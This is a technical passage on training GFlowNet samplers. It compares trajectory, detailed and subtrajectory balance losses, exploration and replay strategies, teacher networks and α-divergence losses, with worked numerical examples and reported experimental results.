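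Madan and colleagues measured both effects on an 8 × 8 grid by comparing gradients from 64 trajectories with gradients from 1,024. Detailed balance gave the most consistent gradients and trajectory balance the least, with subtrajectory balance (λ = 0.8) in between. They used the large-batch gradient of trajectory balance as a reference, because its average follows the reverse KL. In the middle of training, small batches of subtrajectory balance came closer to this reference than small batches of trajectory balance did, because the lower noise of subtrajectory balance more than made up for its bias.

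Subtrajectory balance can therefore find more modes while following a mode-seeking gradient, because it follows that gradient more accurately. On grids with a very low score between the modes, trajectory balance missed some modes whenever the grid was larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance with λ = 0.9 continued to do well.

The advantage of subtrajectory balance over trajectory balance also seems to grow with the length of the trajectory. Madan and colleagues trained samplers to build antimicrobial peptides of up to 60 amino acids and fluorescent proteins of 237. The 100 best peptides had an average score of 0.96 under subtrajectory balance and 0.90 under trajectory balance. For the proteins, the averages were 1.18 and 0.76. A step-level loss averaged only 0.30 on the proteins, probably because information about the score had to pass back through so many flow estimates. These averages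 measure how good the best sequences were, not whether the sampler drew them in the right proportions. On a molecule task that provides better evidence on proportions, subtrajectory balance had a higher correlation between log-probability and log score than either of the other losses and was less sensitive to its settings.

### Intermediate scores and the bit-sequence test

Hu and colleagues compared the three losses on strings of 120 bits, which the sampler builds from eight-bit words in 15 steps. The target has 60 modes, and a mode counts as found once the sampler draws a string that differs from it in no more than 30 bits. Each loss had five runs of up to 250,000 training steps. These are the results with the ordinary squared error:

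| | Runs that found all 60 modes | Median steps needed | Rank correlation between probability and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1 of 5 | – | 0.81 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 4 of 5 | 50,600 | 0.81 |
| Detailed balance | 5 of 5 | 13,400 | 0.79 |

Detailed balance did best at finding modes, although step-level training had done worst on the proteins. This is probably because Hu and colleagues used a "forward-looking" parameterization for detailed and subtrajectory balance. It writes the flow as F(s) = R(s) · F̃(s), where R(s) is a score for the partial string and the network learns only the correction F̃(s). The score then enters the loss at every step and doesn't have to propagate back from the end. Trajectory balance didn't use this parameterization, so the test does not isolate the effect of training on shorter pieces.

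Detailed balance found every mode but had a slightly lower correlation than trajectory balance. (Hu and colleagues left out collapsed runs when they computed the correlations, which flatters trajectory balance.)

Intermediate scores do not change the correct sampler, because F̃(s) can still make up any difference between R(s) and the true flow. How much they speed up training depends on how well a partial explanation's score predicts the scores of the explanations that can be built from it. In the clinic's example, the graph with only sleep → stress and the graph with only sleep → pain have the same low score, 0.0125. About ten times as much flow should pass through the first, because it leads to a good graph and the second doesn't. Since the two scores are equal, the network has to learn the whole difference in flow. Partial programs or proofs may not have a meaningful score.

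### Learning the flows for the current sampler

Ordinary subtrajectory balance adjusts the flows and the sampler together, so an update can shrink an error by changing whichever of the two is easier to change. Niu and colleagues separate the two tasks:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the sampler.
2. Hold the forward policy fixed and fit the log flows by minimizing the squared errors over all stretches.
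3. Use those flows to estimate the gradient of reverse KL, and update the forward policy.

On a 256 × 256 grid, this method converged faster and more steadily than an earlier version that fitted the flows with a standard reinforcement-learning rule. Both versions ended closer to the target than subtrajectory balance. Niu and colleagues also tested the method on Bayesian networks with ten nodes, where its best 100 graphs had a higher average score than those from subtrajectory balance and were about as diverse. The two methods that fit the flows separately also had smaller estimated distances from the target.

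The method explicitly minimizes reverse KL, so its results suggest that much of the trouble with on-policy training comes from poor estimates of the reverse KL gradient. But better estimates cannot help with graphs that the sampler never draws. Niu and colleagues also tried searching around high-scoring graphs for new training examples, which raised the average score further but noticeably reduced diversity.

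### Shifting weight between the two policies

Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, keep the pieces but change the condition. Their α-GFN introduces a mixing weight a (α in the paper) between zero and one. For a stretch of m steps from s to s′, the condition becomes

a^m · F(s) · P_F(s → … → s′) = (1 − a)^m · F(s′) · P_B(s → … → s′ | s′)

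At a = 0.5, this is ordinary subtrajectory balance. Any other value adds m · log(a / (1 − a)) to the log error, or about 0.41 per step at a = 0.6. Chen and colleagues argue that a value above 0.5 makes the sampler greedier because it shrinks small step probabilities fastest, while a value below 0.5 makes it more exploratory. In their experiments, step choices were less random above 0.5 and more random below it.

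This explanation treats each step probability as if it could change independently, but the probabilities of all next steps must add up to one. Adding the same constant to every next step's error does not change the average gradient on the sampler's own draws. The effect must therefore come from something else, such as changes in the flow estimates, noisier updates or off-policy draws.

Chen and colleagues warn that a sampler trained with a fixed weight a other than 0.5 may not match the target. The mismatch can arise when explanations differ in length. Absorbing the extra factors into the flows turns the condition back into ordinary balance, but multiplies each score by (1 − a)/a once for every step. For causal graphs at a = 0.6, each additional edge would cut a graph's probability by a third relative to its proper share. If all explanations take the same number of steps, the factor is the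 same for all and cancels out.

To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues hold *a* away from 0.5 for the first part of training and gradually return it to 0.5. On one set-building task, this raised the number of modes found with detailed balance from about 25 to 56. The number hardly changed with subtrajectory balance and intermediate scores, which already found nearly 90. They count every distinct sample above a score threshold as a mode, which favors greedier samplers.

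### Choosing the length of the pieces

Trajectory balance is a good choice when trajectories are short or when another source supplies good ones, as in the off-policy causal-graph tests. It doesn't rely on estimates of intermediate flows, which can be wrong, so the score reaches every step at once. The main risk with long trajectories is noise, which can cause collapse before the estimates improve.

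Detailed balance works best when partial explanations have informative scores, or when the training data contain only fragments of trajectories. Without such scores, the sampler may learn the early steps of a long construction very slowly. The detailed balance loss can also be misleadingly small. For the earlier 20-edge graph with every step probability 10% too high, it averages about 0.01, compared with 4.0 for trajectory balance.

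Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give a bound that reflects how small step errors accumulate:

forward KL + reverse KL ≤ C · √( K · average squared log error )

Both divergences compare finished explanations. The factor C is at most 2 for trajectory balance, but for detailed balance it can be as large as the average number of steps under the forward policy plus the average under the backward policy. With 21 steps, C can be as large as 42. The factor K depends on how well the training data cover the pieces that the forward and backward policies use at different rates. If training never includes one of those pieces, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however small the loss is.

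Subtrajectory balance is a sensible default for long constructions without useful intermediate scores, and values of λ between 0.8 and 1 did well in experiments by Madan and colleagues. It is less suitable when the sampler can stop after any step and the stopping probabilities replace learned flows. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* points out that every stretch of the construction then constrains the stopping probabilities at its two ends. A text of 100 words has 5,050 stretches, and each stopping probability appears in 100 of them. These constraints are hard to satisfy together, and their gradients accumulate in the part of the network that computes the stopping probabilities.

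## Choosing which trajectories to train on

A balance loss corrects the sampler only on the trajectories in its training batches, so a large error on any other trajectory goes uncorrected. The ideal source of trajectories would concentrate on the largest errors, but nobody knows in advance where those are, and every practical source misses some trajectories.

The default is to train on the sampler's own draws. This corrects the probabilities of explanations the sampler already produces often, but does almost nothing for one it has dropped, as in the example of the missing explanation. People use the other sources mostly to get dropped explanations back into the batches, and usually mix them with the sampler's own draws.

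### Random steps

The simplest change is to choose each step uniformly from the permitted ones with probability ε, and otherwise to follow the forward policy. For causal graphs, Deleu starts with ε = 1, so the first trajectories are completely random, and gradually lowers ε to a small positive value.

This is enough for the clinic's 25 graphs. A random construction has seven options at the empty graph (six edges or stopping), five after the first edge, and two once it has built the chain pain → stress → sleep. The chain's two edges can be added in either order, so a random construction produces that graph about once in 35 attempts. Training on these attempts would soon correct even a collapsed sampler on that graph.

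In larger spaces, random steps mainly correct the sampler's probabilities for explanations close to those it already draws. Suppose a table has 20 columns, and a missing mode contains five edges that the sampler never adds on its own. If one step in ten is random and each random step chooses among about 300 edges, about one in 100 billion trajectories that add 20 edges will include all five. The odds are better if the network has learned to add the other four edges once the first is present.

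A tempered policy raises the forward policy's step probabilities to a power below one and rescales them to sum to one. With a power of one half, a step with probability 0.001 rises to about 0.03 if there is only one alternative. Tempering keeps the steps in the same order of probability, so it wastes fewer draws than choosing uniformly, but a step with probability one in a billion still rises to only about 0.00003.

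Random steps can also make a sampler worse. In *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared several sources of trajectories on a 128 × 128 grid designed to mislead the sampler. The sampler starts in one corner and at each step either increases one coordinate by one or stops. The 676 best cells score about 2 and lie in four blocks near the corners. A central block scores 0.1, and all other cells score 0.00001. The central block holds about 5% of the target's probability, but it can trap a sampler that has found nothing better. When trained with trajectory balance on its own draws, the sampler found 645 of the best cells on average. With random steps, it found 555, and its distance from the target was about 60% greater.

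A likely reason is that random steps often end the trajectory. The farthest block is at least 204 moves from the start. If one step in ten is random and a third of the random steps are stops, only about one trajectory in 1,000 lasts that long. Whitammer and colleagues explored a similar grid in a better-suited way, by lowering the probability of stopping and gradually reducing this adjustment to zero during training. Good exploration therefore depends on how the sampler builds explanations and what keeps it from reaching the missing ones.

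### Replaying past draws

A replay buffer stores explanations from earlier in training so that later batches can reuse them. Deleu credits the 2022 causal-graph sampler with introducing replay to GFlowNet research. During its training, all new constructions went into a buffer, and the loss was computed on batches drawn from that buffer.

Replay corrects the sampler in regions that an earlier version of it visited, so it mostly protects against forgetting. Even a small share of replay can help a lot. In the earlier example with two equally good explanations, the sampler had nearly dropped the second, and on-policy trajectory balance pulled it back with a strength of only 0.014. If a tenth of each batch came from a buffer that held both explanations equally, the pull with the true Z would be about 0.63, which is 45 times as strong. But the buffer can hold the second explanation only if the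 sampler has drawn it at least once.

A replay buffer can pick stored trajectories at random, favor those with high scores, or favor those with large losses. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (2023) compared the first two methods with training without replay. Favoring high scores was meant to help the sampler explore by having it learn from the most promising trajectories.

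Replay by score is plausible if the goal is to find high scores, but it can distort the sampler's proportions. On the misleading grid, the sampler trained with replay by score found all 676 of the best cells, but it ended about twice as far from the target as the one trained on its own draws (4.5 × 10⁻⁵ against 2.2 × 10⁻⁵). Someone who counted only modes would have concluded that replay had improved the sampler.

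Suppose one graph scores 1,000 and each of 9,000 others scores 1. The best graph should get 10% of the draws. Suppose also that a buffer keeps the 100 best graphs found so far and replays them in proportion to their scores. The best graph then makes up 91% of the replayed examples, and at least 8,901 of the others never appear. In principle, trajectory balance still has the right solution as long as some draws cover everything else, but a network that can't fit every trajectory will fit the replayed ones best.

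Replay can also speed up the collapse onto a few early building steps, because the best explanations that begin with those steps enter the buffer and are replayed. In a language-model test in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, trajectory balance produced about 5 distinct solutions with score-based replay, 642 with a buffer chosen for both score and variety, and 5,198 with replay from the full set of solutions.

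Loss-based replay gives more weight to stored explanations on which the sampler made large errors, whether it drew them too often or too rarely. On the misleading grid it found 669 of the best cells, but the distance from the target was again about twice the on-policy value, so large losses don't guarantee a good training mix either. Loss-based replay did better on larger tasks, and Kim and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed score-based replay in the largest of their four molecule and sequence tasks.

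### Starting from a known explanation

The backward policy can turn any finished explanation into a training trajectory by taking it apart and reversing the steps. Kim and colleagues therefore store only finished explanations in their buffer and draw a new building order for each replay. If they stored whole trajectories, training would correct the sampler only on the orders it had used.

The explanations can also come from outside the sampler, such as from experts or published theories. Training on them strongly corrects the sampler on good explanations that someone already knows, even if the sampler rarely draws them. It doesn't directly correct the sampler elsewhere, and the wrong sampler can reach zero loss on batches made only of known explanations, as in the earlier example with the three good graphs. The batches therefore also need to include the sampler's own draws.

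Local search extends this from known explanations to similar ones:

1. Start from a finished explanation and use the backward policy to undo some of its steps.
2. Rebuild from there with the forward policy, which may lead to a different explanation.
3. Keep the new explanation or return to the old one, either by a random rule that favors better scores or by accepting only improvements.

In the clinic's case, local search can remove sleep → stress from the first good graph, leaving stress → pain, and then add stress → sleep to get the graph in which stress causes both. One more round can reach the third good graph. The intermediate graph is much worse, but local search can pass through it without stopping there. Local search has more trouble when two modes differ in many edges, because it must then undo most of the construction and rely on the forward policy again.

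If local search accepts only improvements, it has the same bias as score-based replay. The trajectories it finds are still valid training data for trajectory balance, but they again provide little information about other regions.

### Three tests on small problems

Whitammer and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training in three settings, using importance weights for the off-policy KL objectives. The first was the 128 × 128 grid where, as described earlier, trajectory balance fitted all four modes well, forward KL fitted them coarsely and reverse KL could miss some. The scores between the modes were very low. The researchers tuned each method separately and ran it five times, with a million trajectories per run. Exploratory trajectories helped both kinds of objective but sped up trajectory balance more.

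Results on two easier grids suggest that reverse KL's main problem was exploration. One grid had 64 × 64 cells, the other had four dimensions with 8 cells per side, and the lowest scores on both were 100 times as high as on the hard grid. On these easier grids, on-policy reverse KL matched trajectory balance and fitted the target better than forward KL. A mode-seeking objective is unlikely to drop a mode if the sampler's own draws reach all of them.

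The second experiment, the molecule task, tested four methods (trajectory balance and reverse KL, each on-policy and off-policy) with four sharpness exponents and four learning rates, or 64 settings in all. Each reported average is over three runs. The off-policy trajectories mixed the forward policy with uniform choices at every step. Off-policy training made reverse KL worse, especially for flatter targets, and made trajectory balance better, especially for sharper ones. Since the two methods have the same expected gradient on-policy, this difference suggests that noise from the importance weights was responsible.

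The third experiment was the causal-graph test described earlier. The researchers repeated it for 20 random graphs and chose the size of the data tables to give posteriors with many modes. The off-policy methods drew batches of 256 from a replay buffer. The table below adds detailed balance to the earlier Jensen–Shannon divergences for five columns. The worst possible divergence is log 2, or 0.69. To help interpret these values, the last column gives the share of the posterior that a hypothetical sampler with about the same divergence would cover if it reproduced that share in the right proportions and never drew the rest.

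| | Divergence from the posterior | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, off-policy | 0.0005 | 99.9% |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0005 | 99.8% |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.28 | 40% |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.31 | 35% |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.66 | 1–2% |

The detailed balance loss is the version that cancels Z, from the 2022 causal-graph sampler. The two off-policy balance losses did about equally well, so for these graphs the source of the trajectories mattered far more than whether the loss covered single steps or whole trajectories. The importance-weighted method also trained on off-policy trajectories but came close to the worst possible result.

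But five columns allow only 29,281 graphs, fewer than the number of examples in 115 batches of 256. Exploration and replay can therefore train the network on much of the space many times over. Ten columns allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, far too many for any buffer to hold more than a negligible fraction. The test shows that trajectory balance learns very accurately when its training data cover the posterior, but it can't establish whether random steps and replay would achieve that coverage in a large space. The test also used only linear relationships with Gaussian noise.

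### Larger causal graphs

Deleu applied the 2022 sampler to tables with 20 columns, for which there are about 10⁷² possible graphs. That is too many to compute the exact posterior, so Deleu drew 1,000 graphs from the trained sampler and compared their estimated log-probabilities with their log scores. The relationship was close to linear, with a slope near one, as expected if the sampler gets relative probabilities right. Deleu concludes that the approximation is accurate "at least around the modes it captures".

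Every graph in the test came from the sampler itself, so a sampler that had dropped half of the modes but kept the right proportions among the others would have passed. The experiment extends the evidence on proportions from 5 columns to 20, but it does not show how much of the posterior the sampler covered.

Comparing the draws with the graph that generated the data doesn't show whether a sampler has dropped equivalent graphs either. A sampler that always returned the true graph would score perfectly, even though it had dropped all the others. Deleu makes this criticism of the standard measures after reporting that the sampler being tested was competitive with other methods on them.

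More data can also make exploration harder. With more rows, the posterior becomes more sharply peaked, and adding a single edge can change the score drastically. Deleu reports that this makes the network harder to train and suggests gradually raising the sharpness exponent to 1.

### A second network that finds errors

A replay buffer can only return to explanations that training has already visited. Kim and colleagues replace the buffer with a second GFlowNet, the teacher, which is rewarded for producing explanations on which the main sampler has a large error. Because the teacher is a network, it may generalize from the errors it has seen to similar explanations that have not yet been sampled.

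The teacher has a score of its own, T(x):

log T(x) = log( small constant + w · (δ + c)² ) + m · log R(x)

Here δ + c is the main sampler's trajectory balance error on a trajectory that the backward policy builds for x. The weight w is 20 if the sampler draws that trajectory too rarely and 1 if it draws it too often. The last term directs the teacher towards explanations with high scores, because most explanations in a large space are poor and the sampler's errors on them are not worth correcting. The number m sets the strength of this preference.

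The sampler has nearly stopped drawing the second of the two equally good explanations. Once log Z_θ has settled, the error is about −6.9 on that explanation and close to zero on the first, so a well-trained teacher would draw the second almost every time. As the main sampler improved, the error would shrink and the teacher would draw it less often.

Each round of training draws a batch from the main sampler, the teacher or a replay buffer, then updates both networks on it. Changing the teacher's target does not change the main sampler's target, so sampling exactly in proportion to R(x) remains a solution. At that solution, no errors remain to guide the teacher, and it draws explanations in proportion to R(x) raised to the power m. Until then, the teacher's target keeps changing, which makes it hard to train, so Kim and colleagues also tried local search around the teacher's draws. This helped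 find modes faster.

On the misleading 128 × 128 grid, the teacher method found all 676 best cells and stayed about as close to the target as on-policy training. On a 256 × 256 version, it found about 2,450 of the best cells, compared with 730 for on-policy training and 2,170 for score-based replay. It was also clearly the closest to the target.

A four-dimensional grid with a side of 32 was much harder. With the teacher, the sampler found 247 of the best cells instead of 17, but the distance from the target hardly changed (1.634 against 1.635, in units of 0.000001). By the score formula, this grid has 1,296 best cells, so even the better sampler found fewer than a fifth of them.

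Two continuous tasks give a clearer view of coverage. One target is a mixture of 25 Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, and the other, called Manywell, has many modes in 32 dimensions. Kim and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on log Z, and the gaps between these bounds and the true value are the reverse and forward KL over trajectories:

| Source of trajectories | 25 clusters: reverse KL | 25 clusters: forward KL | Manywell: reverse KL | Manywell: forward KL |
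|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's own draws | 1.1 | 18.3 | 3.6 | 263 |
| With added random noise | 1.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 | 191 |
| With replay by score | 0.8 | 12.1 | 3.6 | 215 |
| With replay by loss | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 46 |
| With a teacher | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On-policy training left a moderate reverse KL and a very large forward KL, as expected when a sampler fits some modes and misses others. A sampler that reproduced 8 of 25 equal clusters perfectly and missed the rest would also have a reverse KL of about 1.1. Random noise and score-based replay helped only a little. Loss-based replay greatly reduced the forward KL, though its results varied widely between runs, and the teacher reduced both divergences to similarly low values. Every row used the trajectory balance loss, so the large differences in coverage come from the training trajectories.

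Using a teacher requires a second network, which also has to explore. The teacher could miss a distant mode for the same reason as the main sampler, especially if nothing in the training data indicates that the mode exists.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) also trains a second sampler on the main sampler's losses, and tests this on causal graphs with simulated data. It reports better results and attributes them to learning which parts of the search space to avoid. This is encouraging for larger graphs, but avoiding regions that look unpromising is only safe if they really are unpromising.

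### Correcting errors or avoiding them

A sampler trained on its own draws can lower its average loss in two ways. It can correct its errors, or it can stop visiting the places where it makes them. In October 2026, Dall'Antonia and colleagues used this distinction to build an exploration method that needs no second network. The full gradient of the average loss separates the two effects:

∇E_{τ∼P_F}[ L(τ) ] = E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇L(τ) ] + E_{τ∼P_F}[ L(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

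The first term changes the trajectories' errors while holding their sampling probabilities fixed, and the second changes the probabilities while holding the errors fixed. Gradient descent on the second term makes any trajectory with a large loss rarer, even one that the sampler already draws too rarely.

Standard training therefore keeps only the first term, which discards the second term's information about where the errors are. A teacher network uses that information by shifting towards trajectories with large errors. One might try to get the same benefit from a single network by reversing the sign of the second term, which makes trajectories with large losses more frequent.

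Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that this naive version can settle on the wrong sampler. Take two trajectories, and write d₁ and d₂ for their errors including the offset c. With exact averages, the change in the first trajectory's logit is proportional to

(d₁ − d₂) · ( −2 + d₁ + d₂ )

The first factor is zero at the correct solution, but the second is zero whenever the errors add up to 2. For example, the sampler might take the two trajectories 25% and 75% of the time, with errors of 3 and −1. These errors average to zero over the draws, so log Z_θ doesn't move either. Training stops there, although the target probabilities are about 0.6% and 99.4%. The naive method raises the frequency of every trajectory with a large loss, including those the sampler already takes too often, which cancels the ordinary correction.

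Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, therefore applies the push only to trajectories with a negative error, meaning those that the sampler takes too rarely given its current Z_θ. The direction of the update is

−E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇L(τ) ] + E_{τ∼P_F}[ L⁻(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

where L⁻(τ) equals the loss when δ + c is negative and zero otherwise. In the example above, the push now acts only on the second trajectory and moves the sampler in the right direction. If training also draws some trajectories from a fixed exploratory source, the push uses the log-probability of the mixture in place of log P_F.

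The extra correction grows with the square of the error, while the ordinary correction grows in proportion to it. For the explanation that should have probability 0.5 but has 0.001, the extra correction raises the average pull from 0.014 to about 0.06. If the explanation's probability were one in a billion, the pull would rise about elevenfold, from 0.00000004 to 0.0000005. Both corrections are averaged over the sampler's draws, so a batch without the missing explanation contains no information about it. The method strengthens the correction when the sampler draws a rare explanation, but the sampler still needs random steps or luck to draw one.

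Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that, with exact averages and a separate logit for every trajectory, the method's only equilibrium with nonzero probabilities is the target, and that the method converges to it on-policy. At any state, the gap between the largest and smallest errors shrinks at least as fast as under trajectory balance. Near the solution, the two methods behave alike because the square of a small error is negligible. The convergence proof does not cover a network that shares weights across trajectories or learns from finite batches.

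In experiments with four runs per method, the new method had the lowest average error on three other grid tasks, in addition to its large improvement on the two-ring target described earlier. It also beat three methods that train a second network: the adaptive teacher, a related method that seeks novelty, and ACE, whose second sampler concentrates on high-scoring regions that the main one undersamples. On one of the four tasks, however, its results overlapped with those of the novelty-seeking method. The comparison counted updates to either network, so the methods with two networks got half as many training rounds.

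Another test asked the samplers to build peptides of up to ten amino acids that a prediction model rated as very likely to be active against bacteria. All peptides above the threshold had the same score, so a faithful sampler should produce many different ones. The typical number of distinct qualifying peptides was:

- 11,637 for Negative Reinforce Dynamics
- 2,674 for ACE
- 218 for the adaptive teacher
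- 111 for trajectory balance
- 81 for the novelty-seeking sibling

All the methods took a random step 30% of the time during training, which would have supplied rare finds for the extra push to amplify. ACE found more peptides in one of the four runs, so the advantage over it was less consistent than it appears from these numbers. The count also measures only how many different peptides a sampler found, so a sampler could score well and still draw some of them far too often.

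The results were mixed on eight further tasks, where the measure was the average log score of the 200 best objects found. Negative Reinforce Dynamics came first on one, trajectory balance on two, the adaptive teacher on one and ACE on four, although several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A sampler can do well on this measure by finding a few excellent objects, without covering the target.

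The adaptive teacher far outperformed the other methods in its own paper but did much worse here. The two papers used different tasks and training budgets, so they don't establish a general ranking. Negative Reinforce Dynamics is easier to try first because it adds little overhead to trajectory balance. A teacher is more useful when the missing modes resemble ones that training has already found, because it can propose them before the main sampler draws them.

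## Changing the loss to cover more or fewer modes

Squaring the log-ratio error penalizes drawing a trajectory too often as much as drawing it too rarely. Other functions of the error weigh these two mistakes differently, and switching to one changes only a line or two of code. Each function gives the gradient of a different divergence when the trajectories are drawn from the sampler itself, so trajectory balance can become as mass-covering as forward KL or more mode-seeking than reverse KL without changing the target. In experiments, the mass-covering versions usually found more modes but did not always fit the target better.

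### From a loss to a divergence and back

Training can replace the squared log-ratio error δ² with ℓ(δ), where ℓ is a smooth convex function with its only minimum at zero. A sampler with zero error on every trajectory minimizes this loss regardless of where the training trajectories come from, so off-policy training still needs no importance weights.

Hu and colleagues and Fawkes and Hartford proved that every such function has a matching f-divergence. An f-divergence takes the ratio between the sampler's probability and the target's, applies a convex function f, and averages the result over the target:

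D_f = E_{τ∼p}[ f(u(τ)) ],  with u(τ) = P_F(τ) / p(τ) = e^{δ(τ)}

Both KL divergences have this form. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u log u, and forward KL uses f(u) = −log u.

The proof compares two gradients. Differentiating the divergence and rewriting ∇P_F as P_F ∇log P_F gives

∇D_f = E_{τ∼P_F}[ f′(u) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

The expected gradient of the loss on the sampler's own draws, with the trajectories held fixed, is

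E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇ℓ(δ) ] = E_{τ∼P_F}[ ℓ′(δ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

Since ∇log P_F averages to zero over the sampler's draws, f′ and ℓ′ can differ by a constant without changing the result. The two gradients therefore agree if

ℓ′(δ) = f′(e^δ) − f′(1)

Integrating this over δ gives the loss for a given divergence. It can also be used in reverse, with δ = log u, and integrated over u to get the divergence for a given loss.

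The squared loss ℓ(δ) = ½δ² has slope δ = log u, which integrates over u to u log u − u. The −u term adds only a constant to the divergence, because u averages to one under the target. The result is reverse KL, as in the earlier proof, and the ½ removes the factor of two.

For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so the slope of the loss has to be 1 − e^{−δ}. Integrating gives

ℓ(δ) = e^{−δ} + δ − 1

Hu and colleagues call this function Linex(1), short for "linear-exponential". It rises exponentially when the sampler draws a trajectory too rarely and roughly linearly when it draws one too often. The loss is 6.7 for a trajectory drawn ten times too rarely and 1.4 for one drawn ten times too often, while ½δ² gives 2.7 for both. Their theorem also covers single steps and partial trajectories, so Linex(1) can replace the square in detailed balance and subtrajectory balance.

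### Zero-forcing and zero-avoiding losses

Hu and colleagues sort losses by two properties that matter when the network cannot represent the target:

- A loss is zero-forcing if the best sampler available never draws an explanation whose score is zero.
- A loss is zero-avoiding if the best sampler available gives some probability to every explanation whose score is positive.

Whether a loss has these properties depends on two limits of its divergence. If drawing something impossible makes the divergence infinite, the loss is zero-forcing. If never drawing something possible makes it infinite, the loss is zero-avoiding. The paper tests one loss for each combination:

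| Loss | Function of δ | Divergence on-policy | Zero-forcing | Zero-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ½δ² | Reverse KL | Yes | No |
| Linex(1) | e^{−δ} + δ − 1 | Forward KL | No | Yes |
| Linex(1/2) | 4e^{−δ/2} + 2δ − 4 | Squared Hellinger distance | No | No |
| Shifted-Cosh | e^δ + e^{−δ} − 2 | Forward KL plus a χ² divergence | Yes | Yes |

The χ² divergence averages the squared difference between u and 1, so it heavily penalizes anything the sampler draws far too often. Shifted-Cosh adds this divergence to forward KL, which makes the loss steep on both sides.

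The steepness of the loss at realistic errors matters more than these properties, which describe extremes that rarely occur in practice. The clinic's worst graphs still have positive scores, and a network that turns logits into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. A zero-avoiding loss also puts no useful lower limit on a mode's share, since a sampler that draws a good graph once in a million tries still satisfies the definition.

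### Setting the steepness with α

Fawkes and Hartford use a family of losses with an adjustable α:

ℓ_α(δ) = ( e^{(α−1)δ} − (α−1)δ − 1 ) / (α−1)²

Setting α to 0 gives Linex(1), and setting it to 0.5 gives Linex(1/2). As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ½δ². At α = 2 it gives a χ² divergence, which is more mode-seeking than reverse KL. Unlike the sharpness exponent β, α leaves the target unchanged and affects only the errors that remain when training doesn't reach that target.

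The slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes on a trajectory when it appears in a batch:

ℓ_α′(δ) = ( e^{(α−1)δ} − 1 ) / (α−1)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a missing explanation, which should have probability 0.5 but has 0.001, so the sampler draws it 500 times less often than it should. The last column averages over the sampler's draws, most of which don't contain the explanation.

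| α | Upward pull when drawn 500 times too rarely | Downward pull when drawn 500 times too often | Average on-policy pull towards the missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 499 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (Hellinger) | 43 | 1.9 | 0.043 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.0069 |
| 2 (χ²) | 1.0 | 499 | 0.0020 |

All these losses have a slope of about δ near zero, so small errors produce nearly the same gradient at every α. Changing α late in training therefore has little effect if the sampler is already nearly correct.

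If the network cannot match the target, a small change in α can produce a very different sampler, so intermediate values of α don't guarantee an intermediate result. The earlier sampler, for example, has to choose two yes/no parts independently, while its target puts 49% each on "both yes" and "both no". At α = 0.5, its best solution is still the even spread, with 25% on each of the four cases. Above about 0.61, the best solution favors one mode. At α = 0.65, the favored mode has 79% and the other has 1.2%. At α = 0.75, they have 92% and 0.2%, which is close to the collapse under reverse KL.

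### The price of large corrections

At α = 0, the average pull towards the missing explanation stays near 0.5 however rare the explanation becomes, because each correction grows as fast as its frequency falls. This average is very misleading, and doesn't show that α = 0 solves the main problem of on-policy training. About 94% of batches of 64 draws still miss the explanation, and the rest contain a correction hundreds of times as large as any other in the batch.

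The noise depends on the average squared pull. If the sampler draws a missing explanation with a small probability q, and α is below 1, this average is roughly proportional to q^{2α−1}. In the example it behaves as follows:

- At α = 0, it is about 250 when q is 0.001 and 250 million when q is one in a billion.
- At α = 0.5, it is about 2 in both cases.
- At α = 1, it shrinks towards zero along with the correction itself.

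An α of 0.5 is therefore the lowest value that keeps the noise from a single forgotten explanation bounded. This may partly explain why values around 0.5 often work well. When q is one in a billion, though, the average pull at α = 0.5 is only about 0.00004.

Low values of α therefore do more to protect modes that the sampler still draws than to recover ones it has lost. Suppose a mode should have 30% of the probability but has fallen to 5%. A batch of 64 draws will almost certainly include it, and each time it appears, it pulls the sampler back with a strength of 5 at α = 0, compared with 1.8 at α = 1.

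The α losses are also more sensitive than the squared loss to errors in the estimate of Z. With the squared loss, an error in log Z_θ adds noise to the forward policy's gradient but does not change its average. With the α losses, an offset of c = log(Z_θ/Z) multiplies the average gradient by e^{(α−1)c}. If a large table has a log Z of −5,000 and log Z_θ starts at zero, this factor is e^{−5000} at α = 0, so the sampler learns nothing until log Z_θ has come down. If log Z_θ starts far too low instead, the gradient explodes.

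Fawkes and Hartford avoid this by choosing a separate constant for each batch, namely the one that minimizes the loss on that batch. For the squared loss, this gives the batch version of trajectory balance from *VarGrad*. For α = 0, the weight on trajectory i becomes

1 − w_i / (the batch average of w)

where w is the importance weight e^{−δ}. On the sampler's own draws, this is the importance-weighted estimate of forward KL with normalized weights, plus a baseline. It therefore has the same bias that McNamara and colleagues criticized in reweighted wake-sleep.

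With exact averages, a lower α also reduces the shortfall in the learned constant Z_θ. In the example of the missing explanation, Z_θ settles at about 50% of Z under the squared loss, 53% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 0. But if the sampler never draws a mode, no α can correct the shortfall. A sampler that has collapsed completely on one of the clinic's three good graphs settles at Z_θ = 6 instead of 20 with any of these losses.

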